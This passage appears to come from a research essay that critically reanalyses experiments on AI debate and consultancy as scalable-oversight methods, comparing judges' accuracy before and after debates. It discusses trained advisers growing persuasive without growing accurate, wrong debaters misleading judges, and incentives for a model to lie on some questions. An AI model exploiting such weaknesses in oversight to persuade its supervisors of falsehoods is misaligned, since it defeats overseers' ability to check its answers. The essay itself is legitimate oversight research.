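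Hearing both sides therefore accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The other two don't isolate the effect of replies, because the researchers had trained the debaters to win debates and the advisers in double consultancy to win single consultancies. On these stories, a judge can get much of the benefit of debate by reading two separate cases from one model, one for each side.

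Before the lone adviser was trained, the judge accepted its answer 36% of the time. After training, the judge accepted it 50% of the time but was no more accurate. The adviser had also become repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Its gains in persuasiveness did not transfer well to other judges. Across versions of the adviser, the correlation between how often they persuaded the trained judge and how often they persuaded an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for debaters. These results bear on Roger's proposal because they suggest that a lone adviser can become more convincing in ways that have little to do with the truth. They don't test open consultancy, though, since the experimenters still assigned the answers.

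### Measuring whether honesty pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) objects to judging these methods by the judge's accuracy. Experimenters adopted the consultant who is wrong half the time as a harder baseline than the direct answer, but any score for consultancy depends on an assumption about what the consultant will do.

They propose measuring the adviser's incentive instead. Their "agent score difference" is how much more reward a model receives for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A positive difference means that honesty earns more reward on average. Researchers can calculate it without assuming which answer the model will choose, and for any method in which a model tries to persuade a judge.

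Suppose the reward is simply how often the judge accepts the adviser's answer. Using the approximate rates from New York, human consultants earned 88% when they were right and 40% when they were wrong, a difference of 48 points. For a judge who always trusts the adviser, the difference is zero. With this reward there is a simple relation to the old score:

accuracy under assigned consultancy = 50% + ½ × (difference in reward)

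For New York this gives 50% + 24% = 74%, the accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured. The same formula holds for assigned debate. Human debaters won 84% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 16% when they argued for the wrong one. The difference is 68 points, and adding half of it to 50% gives 84%. So with this reward, debate and assigned consultancy would rank the same under the new measure as under the old one.

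The best defence of choosing the adviser's side by coin toss is that the judge's accuracy then measures how much more reward the adviser gets for honesty than for lying, which matters a great deal if that reward will be used to train the adviser. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't predict how accurate a person would be with an adviser who usually tells the truth, so a debate that beats it gives no reason to replace such an adviser. An average can also hide the dangerous cases. If honesty earns much more reward on nine questions and lying earns more on the tenth, the average still favours honesty, but a model free to choose has an incentive to lie on the tenth.

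### People who know that the system is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time provides as many wrong answers to study as right ones, but it cannot show how people behave when they know a model's answer and have good reason to trust it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with two groups of people, telling participants that the system was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which had two options each and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants knew much about any of these subjects.

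In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions. They gave a first answer alone, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they could have scored by adopting the model's original answers. Those who had seen both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, but the overall improvement from the arguments was not significant. When the model was wrong, participants who had read the arguments moved less towards its answer and were more accurate (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with model judges, but those judges also lost accuracy when the model was right, and the human participants showed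 no matching loss.

Some of the successes against a wrong model are less impressive than they look. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant got the answer right although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could simply have believed it. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or combined information from several lines of questioning. This is closer to real supervision, but participants would find fewer contradictions if the model lied consistently.

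The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list helped them check one adviser, so the study tests a simpler kind of help than debate.

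The guided group scored 73% and the unguided group 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first wave of participants, people did significantly worse with the guidance, perhaps because it led them to pursue unhelpful details. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, but ten people are too few to conclude much about working without AI.

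After researching online for 20 minutes, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. An answer with a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they verified one.

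They warn that the same thing could happen in a debate if the judge knows, or can guess, which answer the model prefers. Most debate experiments avoid this by assigning the answers and treating both debaters alike. A company checking its own model's claim to be safe could not hide the claim from its evaluators.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On exam-style factual questions, participants were less accurate when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. Participants may have outperformed the chatbot by answering the questions they knew and deferring to it on the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so the advantage should shrink as models improve.

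In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model as the adviser. Elasky and colleagues have since compared proposer-critic debate with consultancy, but with model judges. Neither study by Recchia and colleagues included a full debate with replies, so they don't show whether one would have done better. They do show that people found it hard to beat the 75% they could get by agreeing with the adviser.

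## Does debate beat the judge's own answer when nothing is hidden?

On fully visible tasks, debate is useful only if it beats the judge's own answer, and with the models of 2024 it rarely did. In the widest test, Kenton and colleagues ran five fully visible text tasks in 2024 alongside their hidden-source ones, with the same four models as judges.

MMLU covers school and college subjects from history to mathematics. GPQA has the same science questions as GPQA-extractive, but nobody sees the expert's explanation. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. In PrOntoQA, the judge chooses between a sound chain of logical deductions and a copy with its statements negated. In GSM8KQA, the judge chooses between two short Python programs for a grade-school word problem, only one of which computes the right number.

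Each question had one right and one wrong option. For multiple-choice datasets, Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong option at random, while Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting one on QuALITY. A random wrong option is often easy to reject, which makes the judge more accurate when answering alone and leaves less room for debate to improve accuracy.

### Four judges on the same questions

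Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters for three rounds. For each turn, it wrote four arguments and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judges answered 128 questions per task, 640 in all, with and without a debate.

| Judge | Compared with the debaters | Accuracy after debate, relative to the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Higher (p = 0.037) |
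| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues show these accuracies only in a bar chart, but they do report that Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 84% of the questions when asked directly. This is roughly its baseline as a judge, so it scored below 84% after debates. The weaker judges could also have scored about 84% just by learning which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred.

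The p-values come from a permutation test, which Kenton and colleagues describe in the conference version of the paper. The test randomly swaps the results with and without debate for each question, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. GPT-3.5's gain narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold. With four judges, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one passes by luck even if debate makes no difference to any of them (assuming the four tests are independent).

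The null result for Gemini 1.0 Pro is also weak evidence. If debate changed whether the judge was right on a fifth of the 640 questions, the judge's accuracy would have to rise by about 3.5 percentage points for the gain to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a gain of two points.

A sixth task used 128 college-level questions with pictures from the MMMU dataset. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was both judge and debater. It got 71% right when answering directly, and debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). On the same assumption as before, with so few questions, a difference would have to be nearly eight percentage points to be significant.

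### Why debate still beat consultancy

Kenton and colleagues list as their first finding that debate consistently outperforms consultancy across all tasks. This is compatible with the table above because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy more when the judge can see the problem.

Let *a* be the judge's accuracy alone. Suppose that whenever the judge disagrees with the adviser, the adviser changes its mind with probability *r*, whichever answer the adviser is defending. If the adviser has the right answer, it can only correct the judge's mistakes, which adds (1 − *a*) × *r* to accuracy. If it has the wrong answer, it can only overturn correct judgments, which subtracts *a* × *r*. Averaging the two cases gives:

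accuracy under assigned consultancy = *a* − *r* × (*a* − ½)

On a hidden-source task where the judge is guessing, *a* is 50% and the last term is zero, so this adviser does no harm on average. On a visible task, a judge that is right 80% of the time alone has four times as many correct judgments to lose as mistakes to correct. If the adviser succeeds 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 71%. The adviser would have to be four times as persuasive when right as when wrong to avoid lowering accuracy.

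If the same judge scores 78% after debates, debate beats consultancy by seven points but scores two points below the direct answer. So when the judge can see the whole task, debate's lead over assigned consultancy may only mean that debate lowers accuracy less than consultancy does. On the image task, consultancy was significantly worse than the direct answer.

A similar problem affects the finding that the truth is easier to argue for. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters (four models, one of them in two versions), and each won more often when it argued for the right answer, most clearly on the visible tasks. But a judge that already knows 80% of the answers and skips the transcript will declare the honest debater the winner 80% of the time. The honest debater's win rate therefore doesn't show whether the debate helped unless we subtract the judge's accuracy without the debate. The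 judges probably did rely heavily on their own knowledge, since stronger debaters raised their accuracy on hidden-source tasks but made less difference on visible ones.

### The same difficulty with other models

Khan and colleagues ran into this difficulty before choosing QuALITY. They had GPT-4 judge debates between two copies of itself on ten public benchmarks. Their baseline was the best result from four ways of prompting a single model: asking for the answer directly, showing five worked examples first, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for a plan before the solution. Debate beat this baseline only on TruthfulQA.

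Taking the best of four results makes the baseline somewhat too strong. If all four methods were equally accurate and each measurement had a standard error of two points, the highest result would overstate their true accuracy by up to about two points on average. But the strict baseline can't fully explain why debate did worse, because Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single plain direct answer, and their judge also did worse with debate when it was the same model as the debaters.

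Khan and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better judging debates than answering alone, even though models often concede when made to defend a false answer to such questions, which should make judging easier. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

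In August 2024, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa repeated the comparison on grade-school maths in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof for each of 100 questions, so that judges chose between two worked solutions. The four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The seven debater models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

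Debate did not consistently beat the direct answer and was only slightly ahead of consultancy. Judges also didn't become more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, although Khan and colleagues had found that trend on QuALITY. The test was small, since a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of four points, and debaters had one turn each, so they could not answer each other. Still, it reproduced the pattern with models from several other developers.

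Some verdicts seem to have depended on which model was arguing. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, although much stronger models took part, and the Llama 2 7B judge preferred Llama 2 13B. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest. If judges favour arguments that resemble their own writing, a stronger debater's better reasoning may count for less.

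### Were these the wrong judges?

Kenton and colleagues give little weight to the two judges that did worse after debates. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is weak evidence about supervision because the model was as capable as the debaters. Their conclusion that debate brings a small benefit or none therefore rests on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, neither of which did worse after debates.

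Their explanation for Gemma is plausible, because on the hidden-source tasks Gemma could get answers from an article but not from a debate about it. It seems to have had particular trouble weighing two opposed arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, adds that as models became more capable, judges tended to check criticism themselves instead of accepting it on authority.

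But stronger judges also fail to use good arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had chosen the wrong answer. They attributed 11 of the mistakes to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, and the judge had ignored it. A judge's general ability also doesn't predict well how much it gains from debate. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good judges, but only GPT-3.5 gained significantly.

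The explanation for Gemini 1.5 Pro is less convincing. A judge with nothing to gain from a debate should do equally well with or without one, but this judge did worse with it. It also had room to improve, since it got 16% of the questions wrong when answering alone without writing out any reasoning. A debate gave it up to 900 words of argument to consider, but about half of those words supported the wrong answer and were written by a model as capable as the judge. Excluding this judge makes sense if the question is whether weak models can supervise strong ones, but its result still shows that reading a debate can be worse than ignoring it.

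### Does training the judge help?

Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the way developers train models favours direct answers in this comparison. Users mostly ask questions and expect answers, and developers choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on question-answering benchmarks. Training includes much less debate judging. If this is the cause, a little training on debates should make judges more accurate with a debate than when they answer directly.

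Their own experiments give this mixed support. Judges were more likely to favour an answer because it came first or second in debates than in the other conditions, as one might expect if the format was unfamiliar to them. But showing the judge six worked examples of the task did not significantly help, and asking it to reason step by step made no difference or lowered its accuracy. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues found that two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by about six points but did not improve GPT-3.5's.

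A forum post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, reports a more direct test. The experimenter took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and kept only the right answer and the wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated most plausible. The experimenter trained one copy of each judge model on 500 debates labeled with the right answers, and another copy, the "blind" judge, on the same questions and answers without the debates. The blind judge is a fair baseline because it had the same chance to learn what the questions were like. The experimenter then tested the judges on 1,000 other questions.

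| Judge model | Blind judge | Debate between copies of the judge model | Debate between copies of GPT-4o | GPT-4o debaters, best of four arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.9% (not significant) | Same as previous column | Not reported |

With the best debaters, both weaker judges gained six to seven points. If we treat the blind GPT-4o judge's 79.8% as the ceiling, debate closed 57% of the gap for GPT-3.5 and almost all of it for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also gained nearly five points from debates between copies of itself, which is further evidence that debate can help a judge that is as capable as the debaters.

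A GPT-3.5 judge that had not been trained on debates scored below the blind judge's 69.2% with every debater. The comparison is uneven because the blind judge had been trained on the task and this one had not. However, the experimenter also reports negative results from debate without training in general.

So judges can learn to use debates on a task where nothing is hidden from them, as Kenton and colleagues had predicted. The results don't show what the judges learned, or whether ordinary training had held them back or judging is a hard skill that takes practice. The experimenter notes that models trained to be helpful and harmless may argue poorly for answers they can identify as false. A trained judge could learn to recognise half-hearted arguments, which would stop working against a debater that argues well for false answers.

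The gain also depended on the training data. When the experimenter trained judges on debates by models of mixed ability, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the results were negative. The experimenter guesses that those judges learned to ignore the debates. The method also needs 500 questions with known answers, so developers who want to use debate on questions that nobody can answer would have to train the judge on easier ones and hope that the skill carries over.

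### Newer models

All these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Results with newer models are more varied. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped untrained judges on code and logic problems in the three most capable debater-judge pairs, but not in the other two. Their main baseline was open consultancy. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became more accurate after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though not statistically significantly.

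## How often does a debate turn a correct judgment into a wrong one?

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but one improved after debates and the other got worse. The change in a judge's accuracy depends on both how many mistakes the judge corrects and how many correct answers the judge abandons. A judge who does ten of each changes twenty answers but ends with the same score.

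The loss rate, *h*, is the share of initially correct judgments that become wrong. The correction rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong judgments that become right. If *A₀* is the judge's accuracy before the debate and *A₁* her accuracy afterwards, then:

A₁ = A₀ × (1 − h) + (1 − A₀) × r

The first term is the correct answers she keeps, and the second is the mistakes she corrects. Debate lowers her accuracy when A₀ × h is larger than (1 − A₀) × r, which is the same as:

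h / r > (1 − A₀) / A₀

Suppose a judge abandons 10% of her correct answers (h) and corrects 30% of her wrong ones (r). If she starts at 50% accuracy on 100 questions, she loses 5 correct answers and gains 15, so she rises to 60%. If she starts at 85%, she loses 8.5 and gains 4.5, so she falls to 81%, even though she weighs arguments equally well in both cases. Her accuracy stays the same if she starts at r / (r + h), or 75%.

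If a judge starts at 50% accuracy, as on most hidden-source tasks, debate raises accuracy whenever the correction rate (the share of wrong judgments it makes right) exceeds the loss rate (the share of right judgments it makes wrong). Gemini 1.5 Pro started at 84% in the 2024 experiments, and at that level the correction rate has to be more than five times the loss rate.

The two rates probably also change with the judge's starting accuracy. A judge who is 85% accurate has mostly hard questions left to correct, though she may be less likely to abandon her correct answers. So the formula can explain a result after the fact, but rates measured at 50% accuracy are only a rough guide to the rates at 85%.

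### Five models, before and after

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computers and images of black holes. One pair is about supersonic passenger flights. In the true statement, the United States banned them in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. In the false one, the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unviable.

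Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. It had no source that the judge couldn't see. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. Each debate appeared in two versions, with the order of the arguments swapped, which gave just under 200 judgments per model. The table shows results for the larger models when they judged without instructions about what to believe. Its counts follow from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

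| Judge | Accuracy before | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 17 of 162 (10.5%) | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 2 of 168 (1.2%) | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 11 of 171 (6.4%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 11 of 180 (6.1%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 96.0% |

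Every judge that changed some correct answers to wrong ones still corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it lost of its correct ones. Three of these judges ended up less accurate anyway, because they started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case. It corrected most of its 16 wrong answers, but losing 6% of its 180 correct answers cancelled the gain.

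Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = 0.044), but Sonnet 4's loss (p = 0.068) deserves more weight than "not significant" suggests. If each changed answer were independently as likely to be a gain as a loss, 22 changes would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 5 less than 2% of the time. The published p-value is higher because Carro and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they make. However, every claim appears in two debates, so the 17 losses could come from as few as nine claims.

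Sonnet 4 also did worse after hearing a single adviser that was wrong half the time. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), as it changed 22 of its 162 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 7 of its 30 wrong answers. Its final accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and a single adviser, so a second debater made little difference for this judge.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, and that Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit. But GPT-5.2 gained the most, and it is newer than Sonnet 4 and presumably even closer to Opus 4.5. They also don't report how often Opus 4.5 would answer the questions correctly on its own. That could matter, since Elasky and colleagues found little benefit on code and logic problems where the critic was no better than the judge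 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Small models that preferred the first argument

Three small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but neither of these drops was statistically significant.

After the debate, Gemma's verdict depended mainly on which argument came first, even though it had answered most of these questions correctly beforehand. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second. It therefore sided with the first debater in 68% of the debates where that debater was right and in 73% of those where that debater was wrong. This makes Gemma's collapse in accuracy a poor measure of how persuasive the wrong debater was.

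Llama had a milder form of the same problem, at 83.3% and 42.4%. If the right argument had always come first, debate would have appeared to help Llama by nine points. Carro and colleagues found no significant position bias in Sonnet 4 when they tested it with injected beliefs, so position probably doesn't explain its losses.

### The instructions changed too

Before the debate, the researchers asked each model only which statement was correct and how confident it was. Afterwards, they gave it the transcript and its earlier answer, and told it to think step by step and judge only from its prior belief and the arguments, not general knowledge. The paper's appendix contains no separate version of this prompt for judges without injected beliefs.

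This instruction could lower accuracy by itself. Sonnet 4 could correctly answer about 85% of the questions. In the supersonic debate, the debater defending the false statement argues that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't functionally exist. A judge that draws on its knowledge of Concorde, which carried passengers in 1976, can dismiss this argument at once. A judge that obeys the instruction has only its earlier choice and three rounds of confident arguments that contradict each other. Even if the opposing debater mentions Concorde, the judge still has to decide whether to believe the claim.

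Thinking step by step, by contrast, probably raises accuracy, so part of GPT-5.2's gain may come from that. The measured change combines the effects of the debate, the ban on general knowledge and the reasoning. All the larger models seem to have received the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why one model's accuracy rose and another's fell, but models may differ in how strictly they follow them. Asking each judge the second question in the same words but without a transcript would have separated the debate's effect from the other two with little extra work.

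The researchers wanted the judges to rely on the debate instead of what they already knew. That is reasonable if known facts stand in for questions nobody can answer. But a real supervisor would have no reason to ignore what she knows, so Sonnet 4's loss is weak evidence about how it would perform as a supervisor.

### People started below chance

In the main condition, the accuracy of 92 online participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment. Two other groups read debates and answered again, then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. Their answers just before the discussion also measure the effect of debate alone, so they belong in the comparison.

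| What people heard | Accuracy before | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main condition | 41.3% | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 7 of 66 (10.6%) | 21 of 61 (34.4%) | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 50.5% | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 18 of 52 (34.6%) | 54.3% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 16 of 39 (41.0%) | 48.8% |

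The correction rate is nearly the same in all three debate groups. Across these groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of ten points is therefore a better estimate than the sixteen points in the abstract, which come from the group that started with the lowest accuracy.

Carro and colleagues designed the task so that people's initial accuracy would be low. They chose topics few people know about and wrote false statements as detailed and plausible as the true ones. They also wanted about half the participants to begin with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, to observe changes in both directions. Where one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. A false general belief makes people more likely to choose the false specific statement. In the main condition, only 9 of the 45 people who held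 such a belief chose the right statement at first, compared with 29 of the other 47.

After the debate, the people with false general beliefs were right 44.4% of the time, up from 20%, while the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Most of the gain came from people who started far below chance and were still below it afterwards. The two groups' combined final score of 57.6% has a standard error of about five points, so it isn't clearly better than chance, though the 58.6% for all 324 people is.

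Random guessing is unlikely to explain the improvement. Changing answers at random would tend to raise accuracy from 41% towards 50%, but it would turn correct answers wrong at the same rate as it turned wrong answers correct. In the main condition, people changed 10.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones and 35.2% of their wrong answers to correct ones. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

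The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. Much of this difference comes from their starting accuracy. Across the three groups, people abandoned 15.9% of their correct answers and corrected 34.7% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a person who started at Sonnet 4's 85.3% would fall to about 77%, slightly below where Sonnet 4 ended. At Sonnet 4's rates, a judge who started at 48.5% would rise to about 53%. People still seem better at correcting mistakes, though Sonnet 4's correction rate is based on only 28 wrong answers. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models' high starting accuracy left little room for improvement.

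People who heard a single adviser switched from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong answers to right ones at almost the same rate, as one would expect if they often followed the adviser whether or not it was right. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy fell. In the main debate condition, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

### False beliefs that hardened

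To give the models a lower starting point, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and others to hold the false one. This worked, as judges with a false belief usually chose the false specific statement before the debate.

| Judge | Accuracy with a true belief | Accuracy with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
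| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 had gained the most from debate without injected beliefs, but debate made it less accurate when it held a false one. Before the debate, it chose the right statement 33 times despite its instructions. Afterward, it abandoned 28 of those answers and corrected 6 of its 165 wrong ones. A large gain with true beliefs offset this large loss, so its average accuracy across the two groups rose by one point. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with both true and false beliefs, but still got most questions wrong when they held a false belief.

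The most extreme hardening occurred in Qwen when the researchers combined the instruction with a fictional persona and a direct adjustment of the model's internal activity, both meant to strengthen the false belief. Qwen's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%. It corrected none of its wrong answers, and its confidence rose from 93 to 98.

One reason may be that a debate always includes someone who agrees with the judge. Carro and colleagues required the debater with the false statement to argue consistently from the false general belief, so a judge who held that belief always heard new arguments for it. In consultancy, a single adviser sometimes contradicts the judge, and no one defends the judge's view. The accuracy of Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy but fell after debate. However, consultancy also lowered the accuracy of Sonnet 4 judges with a true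 belief from 92% to 75%.

These judges probably didn't believe anything false in the ordinary sense. The researchers told them to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict. A model that plays a sceptic well will reject good evidence because that is part of the role, and GPT-5.2's results look a lot like that. By contrast, accuracy more than doubled among people who really held the false general belief.

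Adding judges did not reliably solve the problem. The accuracy of majority votes by groups of three people rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after the debate, but votes by three or seven copies of Sonnet 4 with mixed beliefs did not improve significantly. When three copies had to discuss the question and agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), mostly in panels where two of the three held the true belief. Of 386 panels, 24 went from right to wrong. But about 16 panels reached no agreement, which Carro and colleagues counted as wrong, so up to two thirds of those 24 losses could be failures to agree rather than agreement on a false answer.

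### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues used the same before-and-after design on COVID-19, a topic about which people already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o argued one or both sides for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. Because GPT-4o had access to relevant sources, this is partly a hidden-source task.

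There were 448 sessions of each kind. The counts again follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Accuracy before | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 43 of 283 (15.2%) | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 85 of 275 (30.9%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) | 60.0% |

People corrected their mistakes equally often with one adviser (consultancy) or two debaters. Debate's final accuracy was ten points higher almost entirely because it turned correct judgments into wrong ones half as often. In Carro and colleagues' results for human judges, debate likewise led to far fewer of these reversals than consultancy, though it also led to somewhat fewer corrections.

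The losses under consultancy came mostly when a wrong adviser disagreed with a judge who was right. This happened in 140 sessions, and the judge gave up the correct answer in 71 of them. In a debate, another debater would have defended that answer. A debater also defends the judge's answer when it is wrong, which seems to have done harm with some of the models but did not lower the overall correction rate here.

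Among judges who were wrong but at least 70% confident, 33.3% corrected their answer after a debate and 41.9% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Debate protected correct answers most among judges who were less than 40% confident. They abandoned 11.8% of their correct answers after debates and 40.7% after consultancy.

The benefit over consultancy also differed between groups. Debate raised final accuracy by 15.2 points more than consultancy among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7 points more among sceptics, which was not significant. The sceptics had started out almost as accurate, at 62.0% compared with 64.2%, so their general views had little effect on whether they judged a specific claim correctly. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can correct people with false beliefs than the label "sceptic" suggests. The NeurIPS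 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

At these loss and correction rates, debate would stop helping once judges' starting accuracy reached about 75%. The judges started well below that, but doctors evaluating the same claims might not have.

Rahman and colleagues also report that GPT-4o judges were 69.8% accurate after debates. Their accuracy was 78.5% when they played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew those personas. Both figures measure accuracy after a debate, so we can't tell from them alone whether GPT-4o would have done better by answering without one.

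### Asking the same judge twice

Carro and colleagues treat a judge's first answer as equivalent to a direct answer from a separate group. This is a fair way to measure where the judge started, and it avoids a problem in Khan and colleagues' study, which measured people's direct answers on a different batch of questions. Because each judge is compared with herself, neither an easy batch nor an unusually well-informed group can create a gain.

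It also makes small effects easier to detect, because judgments that stay the same add no noise. For Sonnet 4, the change of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the direct answers and debates had provided unrelated sets of judgments, the standard error would have been about 3.9 points, and equal precision would have required about 2.6 times as many judgments. It would also have been impossible to tell 17 losses and 5 corrections from 12 losses and no corrections, which would suggest quite different things about the judge.

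The drawback is that the first answer can influence the second. People who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would lower both the loss rate and the correction rate and understate debate's effect. They could also take being asked again as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A control group that answered twice with no debate in between, perhaps after reading something neutral, would show how often people change their answers anyway. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues describe such a group among their human participants.

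People can't forget having answered a question, so they may stick to their first answer when they judge a debate on it. To avoid this, an experimenter can randomly assign people to either answer directly or judge a debate on the same questions. But this design needs more participants and can't measure how often each person switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

A model keeps no memory between conversations unless the experimenter supplies it. Researchers can therefore ask it a question in one conversation, give it the debate in another, and compare the two answers to count how often a correct answer became wrong or a wrong one became correct. Kenton and colleagues matched direct answers and debate verdicts question by question in their 2024 experiments. Carro and colleagues instead showed the models their earlier answers and told them to take those into account, which introduced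 an avoidable influence on the second answer.

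## How does the debater assigned the wrong answer win over the judge?

Copies of one model usually agree on the answer, but the judge in an assigned debate doesn't see this. Suppose two copies of a model each answer 100 two-option questions. Both are right on 85 and wrong on 5, and they disagree on the other 10. A judge who accepts the copies' answer when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree gets about 90 right.

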